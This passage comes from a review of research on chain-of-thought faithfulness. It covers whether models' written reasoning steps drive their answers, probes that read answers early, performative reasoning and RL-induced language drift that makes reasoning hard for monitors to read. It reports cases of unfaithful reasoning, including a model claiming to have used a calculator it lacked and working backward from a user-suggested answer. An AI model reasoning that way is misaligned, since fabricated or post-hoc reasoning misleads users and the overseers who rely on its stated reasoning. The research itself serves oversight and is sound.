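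Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning, but their labels don't support this. The R1 models they tested are Distill versions, which learned by imitating R1's text. These models may have picked up habits that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning, but that is a different claim. Basu and Chakraborty list Grok-4 as a model trained without reinforcement learning, but they note that its developer, xAI, has not said so and that they inferred the label from the model's behavior. Its low score therefore can't count as evidence for their explanation. They also list Nemotron-Ultra as trained without reinforcement learning, yet its necessity score on GSM8K is nearly as high as those of the R1 models. Jia and Mu make a similar claim about R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is open to the same objection because it is also a Distill version.

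OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty could remove sentences only from its visible reply. Their results provide no evidence on whether the model uses its hidden reasoning.

### When a step has no effect

It is tempting to conclude that a step is decorative if changing it leaves the answer the same. One reason to be careful is that another step may contain the same information. Suppose a model works out 37 × 24 in two ways:

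- 740 + 148 = 888.
- 37 × 25 = 925, and 925 − 37 = 888.

Suppose a model answers 888 with probability 0.99 when two steps of its reasoning are both present, 0.98 when only one is present, and 0.40 when neither is. Deleting either step alone lowers the probability by 0.01, so a test that removes one step at a time would classify both as decorative, even though deleting both lowers it by 0.59.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this objection with a formula. They argue that if a text contains k independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews is 0.1%, so k would be at most 1,000. They instead write "at least 1,000" and dismiss redundancy as implausible. But two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as the example shows.

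Redundancy of this kind seems to be common. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the right answer after researchers changed a step they had identified as important, and attributes this to the other steps. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models finished reasoning texts and asked for the answer. On 1,500 exam questions, accuracy was 49.9% without the text and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was still 83.5% with the sentences in random order and 69.6% with all the words in random order. It declined gradually as they cut more off the end of the text, so the useful information was spread over many sentences.

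The True-Thinking Score partly allows for redundancy, because sufficiency measures what a step contributes when the earlier steps are wrong. In the example, the second line would get credit for leading to 888 after an edit had made the first line wrong. But this safeguard can fail if the edits leave the answer in place. In one of the paper's examples of a decorative step, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Editing the check changed the model's confidence by less than a billionth, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. However, the edits to earlier steps change only numbers, and "cot x" contains none. The model could still copy the answer from those steps, so the test could not have shown that the check was sufficient.

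A correct check can also get a low score because the model uses the value in the edited steps instead. If four earlier lines are changed to 890 and the check still gives 888, the model may answer 890. The score then shows which of two conflicting values the model used. The original text had no such conflict, and there the check may have made the model more confident in its answer.

Models may also silently repair small edits. After reading "740 + 148 = 889", a model that can add three-digit numbers in one pass may still answer 888. If it does, it evidently doesn't need the written total, but it may still use a correct one, because copying a number is easier than adding two. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a cruder edit, in which the researchers replaced a step they had flagged as performative with text of the same length from another problem. Across 1,733 reasoning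 texts, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. The unrelated text contained no error to repair, so the models didn't need the flagged steps, although the rest of the reasoning was intact and may have contained the same information.

The threshold of 0.005 is also a choice, and it could be too low or too high. Zhao and colleagues found a direction in the activations that distinguishes high-scoring steps from steps scoring zero, and used it to make a model attend more to a step. The method had almost no effect when they derived the direction from steps scoring below 0.03, which suggests to them that these steps are decorative too. A cutoff of 0.03 would make the decorative share larger than the figures above.

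The small effects of many sentences can add up. Macar and colleagues studied 40 questions on which a hint from a "professor" made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, they picked a reasoning text that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by some of the text's opening sentences, and let it finish. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the professor's option. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so a test of one sentence at a time would find very little. The answer still depended on these texts, even though they left out the hint.

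Some steps matter only occasionally. Suppose a model checks each solution at the end and catches a mistake in one out of 50. In the other 49, the check only confirms what the model wrote, so its measured effect on the answer is about zero. Deleting all the checks would still lower accuracy by two percentage points. Zhai and colleagues make a related distinction between a step the model no longer needs for its answer and a step that was never useful.

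Their own measure, the share of steps that come after the model would first answer correctly if made to stop, was between 61% and 93% for four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500. For QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B, the first step was enough in more than half of the correct solutions. They didn't report what happens with no steps at all, so some of these problems may have needed no reasoning text. If the model guesses correctly by luck partway through, the measure also treats every later step as redundant.

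The share was smaller on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH-500, it fell from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but only from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found a similar trend by measuring how much each step changed a model's final behavior. Responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems were less likely to contain one. However, responses can run to hundreds of sentences, so having at least one consequential step is an easy criterion to meet.

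## Reading from activations when the answer is settled

Editing a reasoning step shows whether the answer depends on it, but it also makes the model continue from text it didn't write. Researchers can instead read the model's activations as it writes, without changing the text. If they can read the final answer from the activations long before it appears in the text, the model may not need much of the text in between.

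### Finding the answer before the text gives it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried this with DeepSeek-R1 and with GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used four-option questions from two collections. MMLU-Redux has exam questions in 57 subjects, most of which mainly test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in each reasoning text, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

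- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, estimated how likely each option was.
- Forced answering, the method from the previous section, made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far. It named an option if the text leaned toward one and otherwise replied "N/A". Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

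The usual kind of probe, which reads one token at a time, predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux 31.9% of the time, averaged over all points in the text. That is little better than guessing. A probe that learned which earlier tokens to rely on was right 88.0% of the time, so only a minority of tokens carried the answer.

A probe could work out the answer from the question instead of reading it from the model. Boppana and colleagues found that a probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, but this is a weak check, because solving the questions wouldn't help a probe predict random labels. Forced answering is more convincing because it doesn't use a probe, and it was also accurate from the start on MMLU-Redux.

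The monitor took much longer to identify the answer on these questions. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved gradually.

### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing without revealing an answer it is already confident in. To measure this, they divide each text into 20 equal stretches and compare how steeply the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rises in each:

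performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|, averaged over the stretches

They also calculate the rate with forced answering in place of the probe:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
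| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the text is performative. Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 75% to 95% over the whole text, and the monitor's from 25% to 95%. If the text has length 1, the slopes are 0.20 and 0.70, and the rate is the difference, 0.50. Because both accuracies end at 95%, this equals the probe's lead at the start.

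If the probe's accuracy instead rises from 30% to 90% and the monitor's from 10% to 70%, the slopes are equal and the rate is zero, even though the probe is always 20 points ahead. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore shows that accuracy rose at about the same speed for both, but the monitor reading the text may still have been less accurate throughout than the probe reading the activations.

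The difference between the two collections is still large, as we would expect from Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessity and propensity. R1 can answer many recall questions without writing anything, but it writes out reasoning anyway. On harder questions, it has to work toward an answer.

Model size had a similar effect. Average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen to 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 88.0% for R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. Large models may be able to answer from memory some questions that small models have to work through.

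The smaller models differ from R1 in more than size, because they learned to reason by imitating its text. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions also failed at most layers, which Boppana and colleagues think may be a training problem. The trend with size is therefore less certain than the difference between easy and hard questions.

### Stopping the model early

If the probe predicts the final answer correctly, the model could stop writing as soon as the probe's confidence is high. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping early saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

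They also report that, with R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97%. The 50% saving is larger than the headline figure, presumably because that figure allows less loss of accuracy.

The GPQA-Diamond result makes it harder to call these texts genuine reasoning. R1 needed some of the text to reach its answers, but the second half added little to its accuracy on average. Early exit measures only the effect of the text after the stopping point, so it can't show how much of the earlier text was necessary.

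### "Wait" and "aha"

Boppana and colleagues then used the monitor to label steps in which the model seemed to correct itself, have a sudden insight or question what it had written. If these steps were only imitation, they should appear as often when the model is already confident as when it is not.

Changes of course were about half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Changes of course made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

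This is evidence that "wait" is not purely a habit of style. But a twofold difference is too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. R1 still expressed doubt in about one step out of 50 when the probe showed no uncertainty, much as it did in the problem about the bolts of fiber.

The connection was also unreliable at the level of single steps. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations seemed to come before the shift, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window and the threshold for a large shift. Doubtful wording is therefore a sign that the model had trouble with a question, but it doesn't reliably mark where the answer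 changed.

### An early answer can still change

A probe can be confident in an answer that R1 later abandons. In one example, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe favored the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 mentioned the difference between the two versions in its reasoning text, and both R1 and the probe switched to another answer. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% confidence would have prevented this correction.

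In another response, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% before R1 began. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. After about ten steps, a reader could not have told from the probe alone which of these two responses would end in a correction.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, provide more systematic evidence that early answers are provisional. They tested five small Gemma and Qwen models on yes-or-no tasks, with a probe that read the last token before the reasoning began. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that ends in "yes" than to one that ends in "no". Guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

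| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was least accurate on the task where reasoning helped most. On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and reasoning didn't help, so this looks like the clearest case of models deciding before they write their reasoning. But the text could still influence them. When the researchers replaced it with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, all five models changed their answer more than half the time on this task.

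Cox and colleagues also steered the models by pushing their activations in the direction the probe had found. This often flipped the answer, and in the larger models it did so much more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. In one example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to match. In other cases, the model wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

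The early signal is therefore more than a correlation. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from influencing the answer directly. Steering had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tried.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in reasoning models that choose whether to call a software tool. In some cases, a probe could read the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Steering flipped the behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the models often justified the new choice in their reasoning text instead of resisting it.

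### What else a probe might be reading

When a model reasons about a multiple-choice question, it repeatedly names the options, and just before it names one, its activations must contain the information needed to do so. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe could therefore be detecting the option the model is about to mention, which may not be its final answer.

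Two probes were trained on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer. Both were tested at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in texts that had not yet mentioned the right one. The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

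In these puzzles, the probe could reliably read the final answer only just before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. There was probably no earlier answer to find, since Llama 3.1 8B, which showed the same pattern, did no better than guessing when it answered without reasoning and got 51% of the puzzles right when it reasoned first.

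On MMLU questions, the result was the opposite. Han and colleagues used the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, and looked only at places where the next option the text mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. Even before the text had mentioned any option by letter, the probe for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline.

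They also have better evidence that the probe reads what the model will say rather than solving the question itself. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

The puzzles and the exam questions differed in model, task and type of probe, so Han and colleagues can't tell what reversed the result. The type of probe can matter a lot. In another of their tests, on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a probe that read only 64 tokens at a time barely beat its baseline a quarter of the way through the text.

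Other work on multi-step problems also finds that answers settle late. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that on mathematics and logic, a probe can read the final answer with confidence at only a few points, mostly near the end of the reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the answer. Steps stopped contributing at about the fifth of six on GSM8K, and between 70% and 100% of the way through on two kinds of logic problem.

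After that point, the models' activations still tracked the logic of the task, but this no longer affected the answer. A probe trained on those activations could find plenty of information that the models weren't using.

### Step-by-step timing

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares activations and text at every reasoning step. It tests nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of problems. After each step, the logit lens gives a probability for the correct answer from the activations. The step counts as aligned if this probability is above 0.3 and the answer has already appeared in the text, or if neither is true.

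On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. The share ranged from 92% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. The paper sorts the mismatches into five overlapping types. It classifies 58.0% of them as "confabulated" steps, which it describes as text that continues after the model has settled on an answer.

The definition of these steps is broader than that and includes any mismatched step at which the probability changes by less than 0.02. A step would qualify if the correct answer had already appeared in the text but its probability stayed low, which is the reverse of an early decision. The paper also estimates that 85% of confabulated steps come from responses in which the model did not reach the answer at least two steps before writing it. The 58.0% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much text follows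 an early decision.

On ProsQA, reasoning text was essential even though its timing did not match the activations. Models almost never solved these problems without it, but solved over 94% with it. Under 35% of the steps were aligned for all five models in this comparison, and in one example the logit lens showed that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answer was settled after a single step.

Across all the problems, reasoning seemed to help more where alignment was lower, with a correlation of −0.42. This pattern depends on one collection, ProsQA, and without it the correlation was +0.09.

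The signal does seem to affect the models' answers. When the researchers removed the direction corresponding to the answer's token from the activations, up to 55% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answers on ProsQA changed between right and wrong. That figure is the largest effect among several settings, measured on 20 problems.

### Tracing how a written number came about

Probes can show that an answer is present without showing how the model arrived at it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable replacement for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features activated which others, then checked it by suppressing some features in the original model.

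In three arithmetic examples, the written reasoning looked similar but came about in different ways:

- To find the square root of 0.64, the model really did calculate the square root of 64.
- For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number was apparently a guess.
- In the last example it needed the same cosine, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine.

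Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8, which supports the last interpretation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one. On the square root problem, the model kept reaching the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

The model derived the cosine value of 0.8 from the answer, 4, so the step is unfaithful. It may still have been functional, because the model could have used the written 0.8 to get back to 4.

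Other examples in the same paper show that relevant features can become active before or after the model writes the related text. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model had features for the rhyme word "rabbit" active before it began the line, and these influenced the words leading up to it. In another prompt, the model had to join the first letters of several words, which spelled "BOMB", and explain how to make one. It produced the letters through separate operations without representing the whole word. Features for making a bomb became active only after it had written "To make a bomb", and it then refused to continue. The model therefore got information from its own text that it had not put together beforehand.

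Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because their method worked on them. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the model may have done calculations they couldn't see. The examples show that these things happen, but not how often.

Newer work tries to make such tracing more systematic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for every reasoning step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds them for selected sentences. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how activations and visible text develop over a whole response. It finds that faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow a similar path through the layers, with smaller differences that depend on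 the stage of the reasoning.

### Training a model to stop after the answer

If text written after the answer is settled does nothing, training a model not to write it should leave accuracy unchanged. Parekh and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Drop the Act* with a method they call ProFIL. Much like Zhai and colleagues, they first used forced answering to find the earliest step after which the model could give the correct answer. They then trained a probe to recognize the steps after that one from the model's activations. During reinforcement learning, a correct solution received no reward if the probe's average score for it was too high.

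They applied this to two R1-Distill models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table compares it with the same reinforcement learning without the probe. "Flagged" is the share of solutions that the probe marked as performative, or the share of planning blocks for tool use:

| Task | Flagged, ordinary training | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
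| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The paper reports reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% on GSM8K is a drop from three solutions in 500 to none. Programming is the only task with a large change. The table gives its accuracy at the end of training, when the model trained with ProFIL solved about four fewer of the 131 problems than the model trained without it. Parekh and Goyal emphasize the best results during training, which were 37% with ProFIL and 30% without. They trained each model once, so neither difference is reliable, and the experiment can't rule out that some of the removed text was useful.

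Because the probe was used both to train the model and to measure the result, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming solutions from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 73% of the ProFIL solutions as faithful, compared with 49% of the others. Penalizing length alone produced the shortest programming solutions, but the probe flagged 37.4% of them, more than after ordinary training.

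After ordinary training, the probe gave 43 programming solutions high scores for performative text. In 31 of them, the model finished working out the solution and then started again under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", as people do when they write up an answer for others. Only 2 of 72 solutions that the probe rated as faithful did this, and none of the 131 solutions written after training with ProFIL did.

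## What reinforcement learning changes in the reasoning text

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favors correct answers, almost regardless of the words that come before them. If likelihood alone shaped the reasoning text, this training should leave the wording close to the base model's. The wording does stay close at most positions, but the gain in accuracy depends on a small share of tokens that the training changes. In some models, the wording has also moved far from ordinary English.

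### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for the tokens that matter most in reinforcement learning. They first had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems and calculated the entropy of its next-token predictions at over a million positions. At half of the positions the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to that of a fair coin toss (0.693, using natural logarithms).

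The tokens with the highest entropy were mostly words that determine how the reasoning continues, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens. The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas.

They then trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes with reinforcement learning. The models wrote complete solutions as usual, but only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy contributed to the weight updates. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did when trained on all tokens. The 14-billion model scored 5.2 points higher on the 2024 AIME problems and 4.8 points higher on the 2025 ones, and the 32-billion model scored 7.7 and 11.0 points higher. An AIME set has 30 problems, so 11 points is about three problems. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

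The experiment measures where a model still has something to learn, so it doesn't show that 80% of the reasoning text is padding. A token such as the "740" in 37 × 20 = 740 can be essential to the answer even when training can improve almost nothing there.

Training also left most of the forks, the positions with the highest entropy, in the same places. After reinforcement learning, 86.7% of these positions in Qwen3-14B's text were also among the highest-entropy positions for the base model, compared with 20% expected by chance.

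### How far each probability moves

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured the change at every position in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They took text that a trained model had written, gave the base model the same text up to each position, and compared the two sets of probabilities for the next token. If p is the base model's distribution, q the trained model's, and m the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

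JS = ½ Σ p log (p/m) + ½ Σ q log (q/m)

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and at most 0.69 when they have no token in common. Suppose the base model gives "so" a probability of 70% and "wait" 30%, and the trained model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is then 0.13, which is above the team's cutoff of 0.1 for a high divergence.

Two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning had near-zero divergence from the base model at most positions. The share was over 98% with SimpleRL, which penalizes movement away from a reference model, and over 83% with DAPO, which has no such penalty and permits larger updates. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than either method.

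On average, the changes were largest at the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end. Numbers and operators mostly stayed the same, while connecting words and terms used in reasoning changed more often. The same word could change in one context and stay the same in another. DAPO also changed some tokens that the base model had been nearly certain of, so its effects weren't limited to forks.

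Even where the base and trained models differed, training rarely promoted a token that the base model had ranked low. At these positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL.

The team then tested whether these few changes produced the gain in accuracy. One model wrote the solution, and the software took the next token from the other model wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set amount. These are the results for the 2024 AIME problems, counting only swaps that changed the token:

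| Model writing | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Part of this result follows from the setup, because a text that follows the trained model wherever the two models disagree is almost the trained model's own text and should be about as accurate. The new finding is that so few tokens had to be swapped. In a further test, the base model finished the text alone after a limited number of swaps. Even the first few tokens from the trained model made the base model more accurate, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps.

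Most of a trained model's reasoning is therefore text that the base model would have found about equally likely in the same place, as the weak form of the imitation hypothesis implies. A changed token such as "suppose" doesn't contain the answer. It probably helps by changing what the model writes next, which can only help if the answer depends on the later text. So it's hard to defend the strong form by attributing all of the benefit to the few changed tokens.

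Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but swapping them changed accuracy. This gives some support to the prompt-augmentation account, in which wording can matter more than meaning. Alternatively, a harmless-looking word could start the model on a different method.

### Language drift

In those experiments, the reasoning text stayed close to what the base model would write. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines how far it could move. The paper uses "language drift" to mean movement away from ordinary human language. A mild example, written in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge.

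To define drift, they compare two distributions over pairs of a reasoning text z and an answer y. P gives the probability that people would write the pair in response to a question x, and π gives the probability that the model would. Drift is the average over questions of

Σ P(z, y | x) log [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible pairs. Nobody can calculate P, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown. Drift is zero if the model writes every pair exactly as often as people would. It grows without limit as the model's probability for something people might write approaches zero.

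The first theorem is that rewarding correct answers allows the reasoning text to drift without limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the least human-like text possible and then gives the correct answer. Mixing more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows toward infinity.

The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning limits drift. A model trained to reproduce example texts has to keep giving them reasonable probabilities, or its training loss goes up. The proof assumes that the source of the examples gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the model can't reduce the probability of any human text to zero. The limit on drift depends on the examples and the starting model, and it could be very high.

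Both theorems are about what the objectives permit. The first defines a training run as any sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no real training method would produce. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that rewarding answers doesn't in itself cause drift, and that some supervised runs could drift more than some reinforcement learning runs. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model.

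### Does readable reasoning cost performance?

According to the third theorem, loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't restrict drift without also restricting performance, which is a more worrying result for anyone who wants to read a model's reasoning.

The difficulty is that their measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and (to keep the sums easy) their answers don't depend on how they wrote out their reasoning. A model writes reasoning with exactly the same probabilities as people, but answers correctly with probability c. Its drift in bits is

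0.9 log₂ (0.9/c) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/(1 − c))

| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.21 bits |
| 99.99% | 0.86 bits |
| 100% | infinite |

The wording of the reasoning is unchanged, and the drift comes entirely from the model no longer making the mistakes that people make. The drift grows slowly as accuracy rises, so a limit of 1 bit on it would still allow an accuracy of 99.99%.

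Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift in their theorem can come from the answers alone. But they argue that on a problem most people get wrong, human-like text would mostly contain wrong reasoning followed by a wrong answer. A model that kept this reasoning and corrected only the answers would write wrong reasoning before right answers, so its words would have lost their usual meaning.

That is a fair description of one way to improve, but a model could also improve by writing the rare correct solutions of skilled people more often. This counts as drift too, although the text would be ordinary English and probably easier to follow than the average attempt. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't determine how much reward a model loses under a given limit, and they haven't yet tested it experimentally. DeepSeek found more direct evidence of a loss with R1, where rewarding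 the model for keeping to one language lowered its performance, but only slightly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a model has to learn something new. If it can already solve the problems, training only has to make its existing good solutions more frequent. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning.

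The untrained models did not stop after answering, but carried on with new questions and answers of their own. The researchers therefore recorded both how often the first answer was right and how often the last one was. They counted a response with only one answer under "last", so the two shares can be added together:

| Model | Untrained, first answer | Untrained, last answer | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
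|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few, so the task was largely new to them.

The last column compares how legible the reasoning was after reinforcement learning and after supervised training. Three small chat models predicted the answer a reasoning text would reach from its first 10%, 20% and so on, without seeing the question. A negative number means that their predictions were less accurate for reasoning produced after reinforcement learning. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, but Qwen's was not. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result.

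The researchers expected this result, but it is limited evidence for their explanation. They used one set of problems and varied its familiarity only by changing the model, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its skill at arithmetic.

Factors other than strange language can also affect the legibility test. In several of the published examples, the model trained with reinforcement learning first restates the numbers from the question in full sentences. This delays the result, so a reader who sees only half the text has less information. The supervised models had learned to write like the solutions in GSM8K, a style that may have appeared in the chat models' own training data.

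The drift in the examples is mild. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for her total and answered 23. The equation is false as written, but its numbers follow the order of the phrase "2 fewer than 25". In another problem, the model described the price of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog, then gave the right price. Someone checking every statement would reject both texts, although their numbers lead to the correct answers.

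In a further test, models from the other four runs replaced the chat models as readers. The Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning predicted one another's answers less well than the supervised ones did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. But the supervised models had all learned from the same solutions, so they would be expected to write alike. Among the Qwen models, those trained with reinforcement learning predicted one another's answers better than the supervised ones did.

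### Swapping in another question's reasoning

A model whose wording has drifted might also have stopped using its reasoning. To check, Sullivan and Koller replaced the reasoning in their trained models at test time, without further training, which the maze experiments did not do. They took 128 questions with the model's own reasoning and answers, and sorted the reasoning texts into ten groups by length. For each question, they inserted five texts from other questions in the same group and measured how probable the model's original answer still was.

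The probability fell in every model, typically by 0.85 to 0.9 for Qwen and by about 0.6 to 0.75 for most Llama models. The drop varied more among the Gemma models. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for several of them and only 0.05 for one supervised version. The size of the drop didn't depend much on whether a model was trained with rewards or examples.

Since the replacement texts were about the same length, extra computation alone can't explain why the original reasoning worked better. It is less clear from the swap which parts of the original reasoning mattered. Reasoning about another question usually ends with that question's result, such as "the total is $70", so a model that ignored every earlier step and copied the last number in the text would give the wrong answer after a swap.

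A second check partly addresses this. When the researchers gave the models only the beginning of their own reasoning, the original answer generally became more probable as that portion got longer. The exception was the supervised Gemma models chosen to match the accuracy of the reward-trained models.

### Strange words in deployed models

The strangest reasoning text comes from large commercial models. In the GPT-5 sample that the evaluation group METR published, some lines contain only a stray punctuation mark or a word or two, such as "Ear illusions." OpenAI's o3 repeats words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow". On science questions, it wrote "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as people do on the web, according to the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*.

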